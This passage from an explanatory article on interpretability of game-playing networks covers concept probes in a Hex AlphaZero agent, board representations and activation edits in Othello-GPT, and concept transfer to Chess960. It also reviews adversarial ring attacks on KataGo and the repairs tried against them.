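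A short-term bridge is a composite concept, "this is a bridge *and* it completes a winning chain", so it makes sense that the network would need more layers to compute it. The researchers suggest this, and also that short-term concepts sit near the output because they directly affect the choice of move. A less interesting possibility is that a probe on the final layers tells the boards apart by picking up the network's estimate of who is winning, as the chess probe for Stockfish's score seems to have done. A player with a short-term bridge has practically won, and moving the bridge's stones to random cells will usually undo this. The shuffled control would not show whether the probe relies on that estimate, because shuffling breaks the winning chain too.

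There is also some evidence of virtual connections in a much larger network, which plays on a 19×19 board. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* shows this network's attention maps, which display how strongly a part of the network draws on each cell. One map highlights the stones Black needs for a winning connection and leaves out irrelevant ones, and another highlights virtual connections. But these are two selected examples, with no measurement of how often the maps match a concept.

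### Positions that require the concept

To test the agent's play, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions for each concept. For the bridge, they placed the pattern at a random spot and linked it to Black's edges. They extended White's chain to the same spot from both sides, so that White would win by breaking through, and added a few random stones to make the position legal. White then plays in one of the two empty cells the bridge's stones share. The agent passes the test if it takes the other cell, which is the only move that doesn't lose the game.

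The test has to be this strict because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so the agent often has no incentive to finish a game sooner. In one position from the agent's games against itself, Black had three bridges and could not be stopped, and the agent valued every possible move at more than 0.99, where 1 is a certain win. In 100 games continued from that position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49. It also passed fewer tests when White had no winning threat, because ignoring the bridge for a move did no harm.

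Dead and captured cells need a different test, since players use these concepts to decide where *not* to play. The agent plays the rest of the game against itself and fails the test if it ever fills the cell.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the interior, edge and ladder concepts to win the positions built for them, but it still failed about 25 per cent of the tests for dead and captured cells. It may represent these cells poorly, which would fit the low selectivity. Or it may represent them well but waste moves on them anyway, because a wasted move doesn't change the result of a decided game. Lovering and colleagues favour the second explanation in a later summary. A test in which the wasted move loses the game would help to distinguish the two explanations.

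### Search finds the move first

Lovering and colleagues ran both kinds of test on about twenty versions of the agent saved during training. The agent began to improve on the tests of play before the probes began to improve, and both levelled off near the end of training. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if the network first learned to represent a bridge and the search then exploited it. The search also started to pass the tests of play before the policy head did on its own.

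The search can pass the test without any concept of a bridge. In the finished test position, taking the second shared cell immediately completes Black's chain. If the search tries that move, it reaches a win under the rules of the game and gives the move more visits. Training then pushes the policy head towards the search's choice. After many such positions, the network can recognise the right move from the pattern alone, and a probe can find the bridge in its activations.

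A bridge in Hex is a composite concept, defined by which cells touch. This network receives the board as a plain list of cells, without the built-in neighbourhoods of AlphaZero's chess network. The researchers compared the first layer's weights for different cells. Surprisingly, neighbouring cells only began to have similar weights about halfway through training, after the agent had started to improve on the tests of play. The researchers also found no clear progression from simple patterns to complicated ones. The search's rules already specify which cells touch, so the agent could play bridges before its network had learned the layout of the board.

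The evidence for this order has limits. The researchers counted the first 5 per cent rise above the starting value as an improvement, but a 5 per cent rise in tests passed may not be comparable to a 5 per cent rise in probe accuracy. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network already represents in another form. However, the search passes the tests before the policy head does, which supports the same order without relying on probes.

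Failing to find a concept in the network therefore does not show that the program cannot play by it. Halfway through training, an analyst could have found little trace of the bridge in the network of an agent that was already starting to win with it. The problem was smaller at the end of training for the nine concepts in this study, since the network had caught up with the search on most of them. But in a program that is still improving, the search probably finds other ideas that the network has not yet learned. These may be among the program's most advanced ideas, and a study of the activations would miss them.

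Jones found that a Hex agent with ten times as much computation for training needs about fifteen times less for search to play equally well. This fits the idea that the network learns in training what search would otherwise have to work out in each game. But search can still help a great deal. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a 13×13 Hex network with and without search. In one training run, the network with search scored 91 per cent against the network alone at 100 simulations per move, and 99 per cent at 800. This network was trained differently from AlphaZero and lost every game to a specialised Hex program even with search, so a stronger network might gain less from search.

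### Four combinations of representation and play

A concept may or may not be decodable, and the program may or may not act on it. The Hex results include an example of each of the four combinations, though some occur only during training.

| Decodable from the network | The program acts on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the bridge at the end of training |
| yes, but less clearly | not reliably | dead cells at the end of training |
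| hardly | increasingly | the bridge about halfway through training |
| no | no | the bridge early in training |

Dead cells are an imperfect example of a concept that can be decoded but is not acted on, because the agent avoids them in most of the tests. The third row depends on the search.

Even the first row is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agent could play correctly in a bridge position without *using* the representation that the probe found. Lovering and colleagues point out that in all their tests of winning patterns, the opponent is about to complete a chain and the agent has to stop it. An agent that had only learned to block such chains might pass many of these tests without representing bridges or crescents separately. The tested agent's scores did differ somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern matters, but the researchers did not check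 whether the agent fails on the same boards where the probe does.

They also did not alter the activations to see whether the agent would stop defending its bridges. Researchers have since run that kind of test on a network trained on Othello.

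## Othello: when the human description is slightly wrong

Othello-GPT is a neural network that takes a list of moves from an Othello game and predicts which moves could legally come next. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to test whether a network given only lists of moves represents the state of the board internally.

Othello-GPT differs from AlphaZero in most respects. AlphaZero receives the board as input and learns from the results of its games. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and its input is a sequence of square names such as C5 and E6. It has no search, value head or reward for winning. Its main training set consists of random legal moves, so its best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The input doesn't indicate that C5 is next to D5 or that discs change colour.

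Othello-GPT therefore can't show how AlphaZero plays, but it is a good test of the methods. Nobody knows the right list of concepts for chess, but the natural list for Othello is short and exact, because the state of the 64 squares and the side to move determine every legal move. The network's input also doesn't include the board, so if a probe can read the board from the activations, the network has probably computed it.

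In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who has no legal move passes.

Before training, the move Othello-GPT ranked highest was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time. After it was trained on 20 million games, the rate fell to 0.01 per cent. Memorised games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

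### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of 20.4 to 23.1 per cent depending on the layer. The error rates on an untrained network were 26.7 to 28.9 per cent, so training the network seemed to have made little difference.

Nonlinear probes, which were two-layer networks, did much better, with an error rate that fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. A probe this powerful might have computed the board itself, but on the untrained network its error rate never fell below 25.4 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

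The linear probes' error rate suggests that they could detect where the discs were but could tell almost nothing about their colours. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time, so discs occupy about 47 per cent of the squares in the test positions. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes did only slightly better than that.

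### Mine, theirs or empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than by its colour. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. In the same comparison, linear probes for colour never exceeded 75 per cent, and nonlinear ones reached 98.7 per cent.

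Two moves show the difference. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts on E4 and D5. Black plays C5, which flips D5 to black. White replies with E6, which flips E5 to white.

| After | Side to move | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| White's E6 | Black | black, mine | white, theirs |

White's move doesn't touch D5, which stays black, but its label changes from "theirs" to "mine". E5 changes colour and keeps its label.

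Suppose the network represents D5 by a number s, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Another number, t, is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when s and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for colour computes

w₁s + w₂t + b

When the disc is black, a linear probe outputs either w₁ + w₂ + b or −w₁ − w₂ + b, which average to b. When the disc is white, it outputs either w₁ − w₂ + b or −w₁ + w₂ + b, which also average to b. No choice of weights can therefore put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. A nonlinear probe can classify all four cases correctly by multiplying s by t.

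For this network, then, "black" is a composite concept. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "theirs" and White is to move. A human observer would more naturally start from the disc's colour and work out whose it is. Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier moves, also fit the labels "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves.

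The failed linear probes had tested for a slightly wrong concept. The same could be true of some pawn concepts that scored near zero in AlphaZero. The network may represent a similar concept that probes would detect under a different definition. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and admit that in hindsight the player-relative labels make sense because both players follow the same rules.

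An analyst can also err in the other direction, by redefining a concept until some probe succeeds. The probe may then have found a correlation that the network never uses. The new labels for Othello are convincing partly because they are as simple as the old ones, and partly because they passed a further test.

### Editing the board inside the network

That test changed the network's representation of a square and checked whether its predicted moves changed to match. After C5 and E6, Black can legally play F3, F4, F5, F6 or F7. Suppose the activations are altered so that the probe classifies the disc on E5 as Black's instead of White's. On a real board with that change, F5 and F6 would be illegal, while E3 and E7 would become legal. If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict F3, F4, F7, E3 and E7. If the edit has no effect and the network still predicts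 the original five moves, it makes four errors by including two illegal moves and missing two legal ones.

Li and colleagues had already run this test with their nonlinear probes. They adjusted the activations in many small steps until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. They repeated the edit over several layers because later layers would otherwise use information from before the edit and partly undo it. In 1,000 cases where the edited board could arise in a legal game, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors for the new board, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

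In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the edited board. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No training game contained such a board, so the network cannot have memorised which moves go with it.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the many small steps with an addition:

**x**′ = **x** + α**p**

Here **x** contains the activations, **p** is the probe's direction for a label such as "E5 is mine", and α sets the strength of the push. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. The simpler method worked as well as the complicated one, which suggests that the directions found with the new labels are close to those the network uses.

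This is stronger evidence than the Hex study provided, because the experimenters altered the representation itself. It is more specific than the chess experiment that shifted a whole group of safety preferences, because each edit changes one square and the rules of Othello determine exactly what should follow. The edits do not work equally well at every layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear representation influences the predicted moves at certain layers, and that the network seems to start using it about halfway through its layers.

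Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped, a concept that a human player would hardly need for this task because the current board is enough to find the legal moves. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network made 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network therefore uses this concept too, though it responds less reliably to this edit than to direct edits of the board.

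### Many local rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each one. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need a layer for every move. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers.

In 2024, a group of researchers examined individual neurons to find out what the network does instead. They concluded that it pieces the board together from many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of these rules, which a single neuron in an early layer carries out:

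If the last move was A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule often gives the right answer. Suppose B4 and C4 are mine, D4 is the opponent's, and the opponent plays A4. The new disc traps B4 and C4, so B4, C4 and D4 are now all theirs. The rule is wrong when all three squares are mine, E4 is empty, and A4 was legal only because it trapped a disc further up the A column. Nothing in the fourth row flips, but the rule still pushes all three squares towards "theirs", so other rules have to outweigh it.

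A person would understand flipping as one rule that applies in every direction from every square. This neuron's rule involves only A4 and its neighbours. The network needs another rule for the same pattern one row higher, which it may have learned better or worse than this one.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, such as an empty square next to an opponent's disc with one of the player's own discs behind it.

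The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern did. They left out the squares around the centre, where the method worked less well. The move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions with the chosen pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of the others. The neurons evidently do what the rules describe, but the move kept more than 1 per cent of its original probability in over nine-tenths of the positions with the chosen pattern, so other parts of the network must support it too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees miss rules with longer chains of conditions, and that other researchers have found mechanisms in the network that do not follow such rules.

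"The network knows the board" explains the step from the board to the legal moves, because it lets us predict what will happen when someone edits a square, even on boards that no game could produce. For the step from the list of moves to the board, it is closer to a summary of a great many special-case rules. It describes their usual combined result but doesn't let us predict where they will fail.

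The network may still have learned a good method. A network that has to work out 64 squares in eight layers will do much of the work in parallel, with separate components for different parts of the board. Even a systematic procedure might look like a long list of local rules to someone who examined it neuron by neuron.

Failures become more common late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is consistent with the error rate of 0.01 per cent, which counts only how often the network's most probable move is illegal.

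### How much of the board

Several later studies support the view that Othello-GPT represents the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar networks on variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" worked in every variant. In networks that had learned two games, probes from one game could also be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as successfully as that game's own probes.

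Chawla and colleagues' working definition of a world model is an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the state of whatever produces the data. This settles part of the dispute by definition, because a board pieced together from thousands of local rules would count as a world model if it were accurate enough.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They trained seven language models of different designs on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, every model's top-ranked next move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models generated two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for linear mappings between different models' activations. The similarity after mapping was often high, reaching 93.1 per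 cent for one pair of models, and they consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes.

That seems too generous, because two models can have similar activations if both keep track of the number of moves played, or of which squares are occupied, without either representing the colours correctly. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. The two with a similarity of 93.1 per cent still chose illegal moves 26.8 and 31.7 per cent of the time on random games, so their shared representation can hardly have been an accurate board. The interventions are better evidence because they test a particular square and a particular consequence.

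Another way to check the original claim is to measure how much of the board can be predicted without accounting for flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the Othello probes with a floor that uses only who played on each square and how long ago, which describes the board as if no disc ever flipped. Only accuracy above that floor is evidence that the network computes flips. On this test too, the claim that the network models the board is best supported with the player-relative labels.

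A more serious challenge is that the network may represent only as much of the board as it needs to predict legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on a model that was trained to predict moves using a million games, then trained further to output the board. It often recovered enough of the board to determine the legal moves, but not the full board. Two boards that differ in a few discs can allow exactly the same moves, and training a model only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them.

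This is compatible with the high accuracy of the linear probes. A probe that is right about 99.6 per cent of squares would get all 64 right on only about 77 per cent of boards if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network uses shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder test may be enough to find them. Edits to the board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and the shortcuts, and that the board as a concept set does not fully explain how the network reaches its output.

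How well the network represents the board also depends on its training games. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 110,000 human games, mostly from championships. The move it rated most likely was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and even nonlinear probes misclassified at least 9.4 per cent of the squares. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests whether a model predicts the same next moves after different openings that lead to the same board. The version trained on human games failed this test for most pairs of openings.

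Cao and colleagues also report that when experimenters replaced even a small share of this version's moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. Strong players' games cover a much narrower range of positions than random games do. AlphaZero also learns from purposeful play, so even if a probe reads a concept accurately in ordinary chess positions, the network might not represent it in unfamiliar ones.

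## Chess960 and Go: concepts that hold only in familiar positions

A network may represent a concept well in ordinary games but badly in unfamiliar positions. Researchers have created unfamiliar chess positions by shuffling the pieces, and have searched for Go positions that a superhuman program misjudges.

### Chess with a shuffled back rank

Chess960, also known as Fischer Random, keeps the rules of chess but places the pieces behind the pawns in one of 960 random arrangements. Memorised openings no longer help, but open files and well-placed knights still matter. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* uses this variant to test how well a network's concepts carry over to unfamiliar positions.

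The network is a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. According to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, it learned from strong games annotated by Stockfish, so it differs from AlphaZero in both training and design. Its rating is about 2750 in ordinary chess but falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. Its input is the position, written as a string of characters, followed by a move, for a total of 79 tokens (units of text). Each of its 18 layers computes 1,024 activations per token.

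The researchers chose six concepts: open files and diagonals, knight outposts (knights deep in enemy territory with a pawn protecting them), control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the queenside, and pawn advances on the kingside. They had no formulas for these concepts, so they defined them by examples. For ordinary chess they used the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960 they collected 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept, and players rated above 2200 labelled them.

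The experiments used three kinds of probe. The first, the *concept vector*, is a direction in the activations, chosen so that positions with the concept score higher along it than positions without. It has no threshold, so its accuracy is presumably the share of pairs it orders correctly, and ordering pairs is easier than classifying single positions. The second is a logistic regression, a linear probe with a threshold. Both read only the token for the network's chosen move. The third is a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens.

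In ordinary chess, the concept vector's accuracy is around 80 to 85 per cent for most concepts in layers 2 and 5. By layer 15 it typically drops to between 50 and 65 per cent, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do and later layers drift towards "alien representations".

Accuracy also falls when the positions come from Chess960. These are the averages over the six concepts, in per cent:

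| Training positions | Test positions | Concept vector | Logistic regression | All-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 82.1 | 76.5 | 62.5 |
| ordinary | Chess960 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| Chess960 | Chess960 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 |
| both | both | 82.8 | 75.4 | 64.1 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop in accuracy from the first row to the second as 10 to 20 per cent, but its detailed results show a smaller drop. Across the 18 combinations of concept and probe, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, or 7.6 on average. Control of the centre has the smallest drop with every probe, which makes sense because the central squares are the same wherever the pieces start.

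### Whether the concepts are shallow

The researchers interpreted the drop as a sign of "sophisticated pattern matching rather than conceptual understanding". But the network could represent knight outposts equally well in both variants while encoding them slightly differently. The direction a probe learned from ordinary chess would then be wrong for Chess960 positions.

Training the probes on Chess960 removes this problem, and the all-token probe recovers more than half of what it lost. The other two do even worse than before. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to interpret, but the training set was also very small. Each concept has 40 examples, and a fifth of them are set aside for testing, so a probe has to fit 1,024 weights with about 32 positive examples. It could easily miss a concept that the network represents clearly. Training probes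 on equally few positions from ordinary chess would show how much the small sample reduces accuracy, but the paper reports no such comparison.

The small collection also makes the results for single concepts unreliable. If a test uses 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a drop of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons. Differences in labelling might explain part of it, since one group of experts sorted the ordinary positions and another labelled the Chess960 ones, and they may not have agreed on what counts as control of the centre.

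The last row of the table fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion. When the probes are trained on both variants, the concept vector scores 82.8 per cent on a mixture of the two, slightly more than it scored on ordinary chess alone. If a quarter of the test positions came from Chess960 (the paper doesn't give the share) and accuracy on them stayed at 73.9 per cent, accuracy on the ordinary positions would have to rise to 85.8 per cent to produce that average. It seems more likely that the probe improved on Chess960 because it found a direction that works in both variants. The original probes' lower accuracy on Chess960 would then be at least partly due to poor transfer.

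A probe can also detect some of these themes from the move token alone, because a pawn move to a4 is a queenside pawn advance whatever else is on the board. In layer 2, the token may contain little more than the move, which could explain why accuracy is highest there. It could also explain some of the drop in Chess960. The network plays worse in that variant and probably chooses the move that fits the theme less often, so the probe can't rely on the move as much, even if the representation of the board is intact. McGrath and colleagues ran their probes on the raw input to catch this kind of shortcut, but the Chess960 paper reports no such control.

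The probes therefore give only weak evidence that the concepts are shallow. The fall in playing strength is better evidence that the network depends on familiar positions, but it doesn't show which concepts fail.

### Life and death in Go

In Go, researchers have tied a failure to a particular concept. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) summarises the rules for capturing. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*.

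In Go, a group of stones is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and dead if its owner can no longer save it. A group usually lives by surrounding two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't fill either one first, because the rules forbid placing a stone that would have no liberties and capture nothing. Beginners learn this in their first few games. Strong players also need to judge life and death accurately, because the fate of a large group can decide the game.

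KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through AlphaZero-style self-play and plays far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see the weights. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

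The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to play much better than the best humans. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misevaluates large groups whose stones connect in a closed ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99 per cent confidence, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring.

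More search helps somewhat, but the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a threatened ring as safe, the search tends not to examine the moves that would save it until the capture is close.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People can exploit the weakness too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, reports that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, beat KataGo in 2022 without computer assistance, using a method learned from the attacker's games.

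### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions containing rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network used very little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was adding more ring positions to the training, which KataGo's developers had done for its later networks. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was replacing the convolutions with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can use information directly from every other point,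 and training it by self-play from scratch.

| Go network | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in May 2023, with some ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

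The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because each network faced a different attacker. Every network still lost many games over rings, including those with far more search than they needed to play at a superhuman or top professional level. The repairs did mean that new attacks required more compute. One attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round network at 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

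In the nine-round experiment, each new network soon won more than 95 per cent of games against its training opponent. The next attacker succeeded with a ring that differed in size, position or contents. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences are subtle to a human and don't make the attack much harder to defend against. A player who understands why one ring is dead can apply the same reasoning to the next, while the network seems to have learned about particular kinds of ring.

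KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local procedure for judging whether a group is alive, and that this procedure fails for larger groups. As a hypothetical example, suppose each stone adds its own liberties to the totals it receives from its neighbours and passes the result on. The count stops at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it returns to its starting point and includes the same liberties again. A ring-shaped group about to be captured would then appear to have plenty of liberties.

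The vision transformer also lost, so convolutions can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with the same weakness may never lose because of it, and so may never learn to correct it.

A network that mixes the two designs has done better in a more limited test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compared two ten-block networks trained on human games, one purely convolutional and one with some transformer blocks. In 720 games that started from ring positions, the original attacker beat the convolutional network 70.44 per cent of the time and the mixed one 23.91 per cent. However, the attacker was not adapted to these networks, and adapted attackers defeated the earlier repairs.

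The researchers also tested both networks' predictions of who would own the stones in the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. If the correct answers are all −1 or 1, predicting 0 every time would give an error of 1. So the convolutional network usually predicted the wrong owner with high confidence, and the mixed network did about as well on average as predicting 0 every time.

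It is unclear whether newer networks have the weakness. KataGo's training site announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks that make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither announcement reports a test on rings, and the earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume the new design has solved the problem.

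### A beginner's concept and the program's mistake

KataGo's strong play is evidence of how well it judges groups only in the positions that arise in strong play, and closed rings of stones are rare in those positions. Before 2022, most Go players would have said that KataGo understood life and death, because it could hardly have beaten opponents who judge groups extremely well while misjudging groups itself.

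A probe trained on ordinary games could have given the same false reassurance. Suppose 3 of 30,000 test positions contain a ring, and a probe for "this group is alive" is wrong about all three. These errors would lower its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which no one would notice.

The human concept of a dead group is still the best description of the error. The ring is dead, but KataGo evaluates it as alive, so it predicts a win with high confidence and doesn't defend. The concept is useful here because it gives a different answer from the network's evaluation, and without it the error would have been hard to identify from the activations alone.

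"Alive" doesn't fully describe the network's own evaluation, though. "Alive, or part of a large ring" would probably predict the 2022 network's output better. No player would have thought to list this combination of human concepts, because it makes no sense as Go strategy. After each repair to the network, an analyst would have to revise the description to specify which rings the network still gets wrong.

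Tseng and colleagues write that these programs "fail to represent" the ring, but the games alone cannot establish this. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations were similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. On the closed ring, those channels also differed between the original network and one trained on ring positions. Some of the network's activations therefore depend on whether the ring is closed, and a probe might be able to detect this from them, although the network still evaluates the position incorrectly.

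The ladder is another beginner's concept that gives these networks trouble. In Go, it is a chase that zigzags across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the fleeing group escapes. On an evenly split set of ladders from human games, a probe correctly predicted the outcome of 59.15 per cent of them with the convolutional network described above and 80.01 per cent with the mixed one. To handle ladders, KataGo's developers wrote code that marks the stones a ladder can capture and gives the result to the network as part of its input.

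Pairs of positions that differ only in the placement of one stone can also show that a model only seems to have learned a concept. Chen and colleagues built 1,000 such pairs to test a language model fine-tuned to name Go concepts and evaluate moves. In the first position of each pair, a certain move creates atari. In the second, the threatened group has an extra liberty because of the changed stone, so the same move does not create atari. The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6 per cent of pairs. In 58.1 per cent, it answered "atari" both times.

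In their results, accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of counterexamples. The model recognised 72.7 per cent of the moves that created atari and correctly rejected 92.4 per cent of the unrelated moves in the same positions, so a test with equal numbers of each would give an accuracy of about 83 per cent. It rejected only 40.4 per cent of the near misses, so replacing the unrelated moves with near misses would lower the accuracy to about 57 per cent, not far above guessing.

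The test covers the words a single language model produces, not its activations, so the figures don't carry over to AlphaZero, but the problem with the counterexamples does. The Chess960 study used positions that clearly illustrate each theme, so even its results for ordinary chess don't show whether a probe could tell a knight outpost from a position where the supporting pawn stands one square away.

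## How fast a list of concepts grows when concepts are combined

An analyst could try to test every combination of concepts to find ones like "alive, or part of a large ring" before an attacker exploits them. McGrath and colleagues' list of chess concepts gives a realistic idea of how many combinations there would be.

### Counting the combinations

About 70 of the 116 concepts they wrote are yes-or-no questions. The rest are counts, which can be turned into yes-or-no questions by setting a threshold, such as "are there at least two passed pawns?" The calculations below treat all 116 as yes-or-no.

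The number of ways to choose k concepts from a list of n, ignoring their order, is

C(n, k) = n × (n − 1) × … × (n − k + 1) / (1 × 2 × … × k)

A list of 116 concepts contains 6,670 pairs (116 × 115 / 2), 253,460 triples (116 × 115 × 114 / 6) and 7,160,245 sets of four. Each set gives one composite that joins its concepts with "and", such as "A and B and C" for a triple.

Many useful composites also need "not", such as a knight fork in which the knight is not pinned. If each concept can appear either plain or negated, the count becomes 2ᵏ × C(n, k), and the number of triples rises to 8 × 253,460 = 2,027,680. For composites ordered in time, the count is nᵏ, because any concept can appear at any step and concepts can repeat. Three steps give 116³ = 1,560,896 sequences, including ones like "check, then a capture, then check again".

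Allowing "or" adds many more rules. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Of these, 218 depend on all three concepts, so the 253,460 triples give about 55 million different rules.

Probing for every composite at each of the network's 20 blocks would require these numbers of probes:

| Concepts joined by "and" | Composites | Probes for 20 blocks |
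|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 2,320 |
| 2 | 6,670 | 133,400 |
| 3 | 253,460 | 5,069,200 |
| 4 | 7,160,245 | 143,204,900 |

If fitting one probe took a second (an invented figure), a single computer would need 59 days for the triples and four and a half years for the sets of four. A thousand computers could finish the sets of four in less than two days. These times are for one saved version of the network and exclude combinations that use "not".

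The number of combinations depends more on how many concepts are combined at a time than on how many are in the list. Combining four concepts instead of three multiplies the count by 28, while doubling the list to 232 concepts multiplies the number of triples by only about 8. The list would probably grow, since McGrath and colleagues call it "merely a starting point" and say it falls far short of the chess knowledge built up over several centuries.

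The count also includes composites that are impossible or redundant. Eight of the 116 concepts indicate whether the next move of the game was a capture on a particular square. A move can capture on only one square, so none of the 28 pairs among these eight can occur. A side with a protected passed pawn always has a passed pawn, so combining those two concepts adds nothing.

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, deals with such redundancy by treating combinations that pick out exactly the same examples as one entry. It arranges the entries in a lattice, from general to specific. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses such lattices to organise the many-to-many relations between human concepts and neurons. How much merging equivalent combinations would shorten the chess list depends on the positions in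 the collection.

### Too few examples

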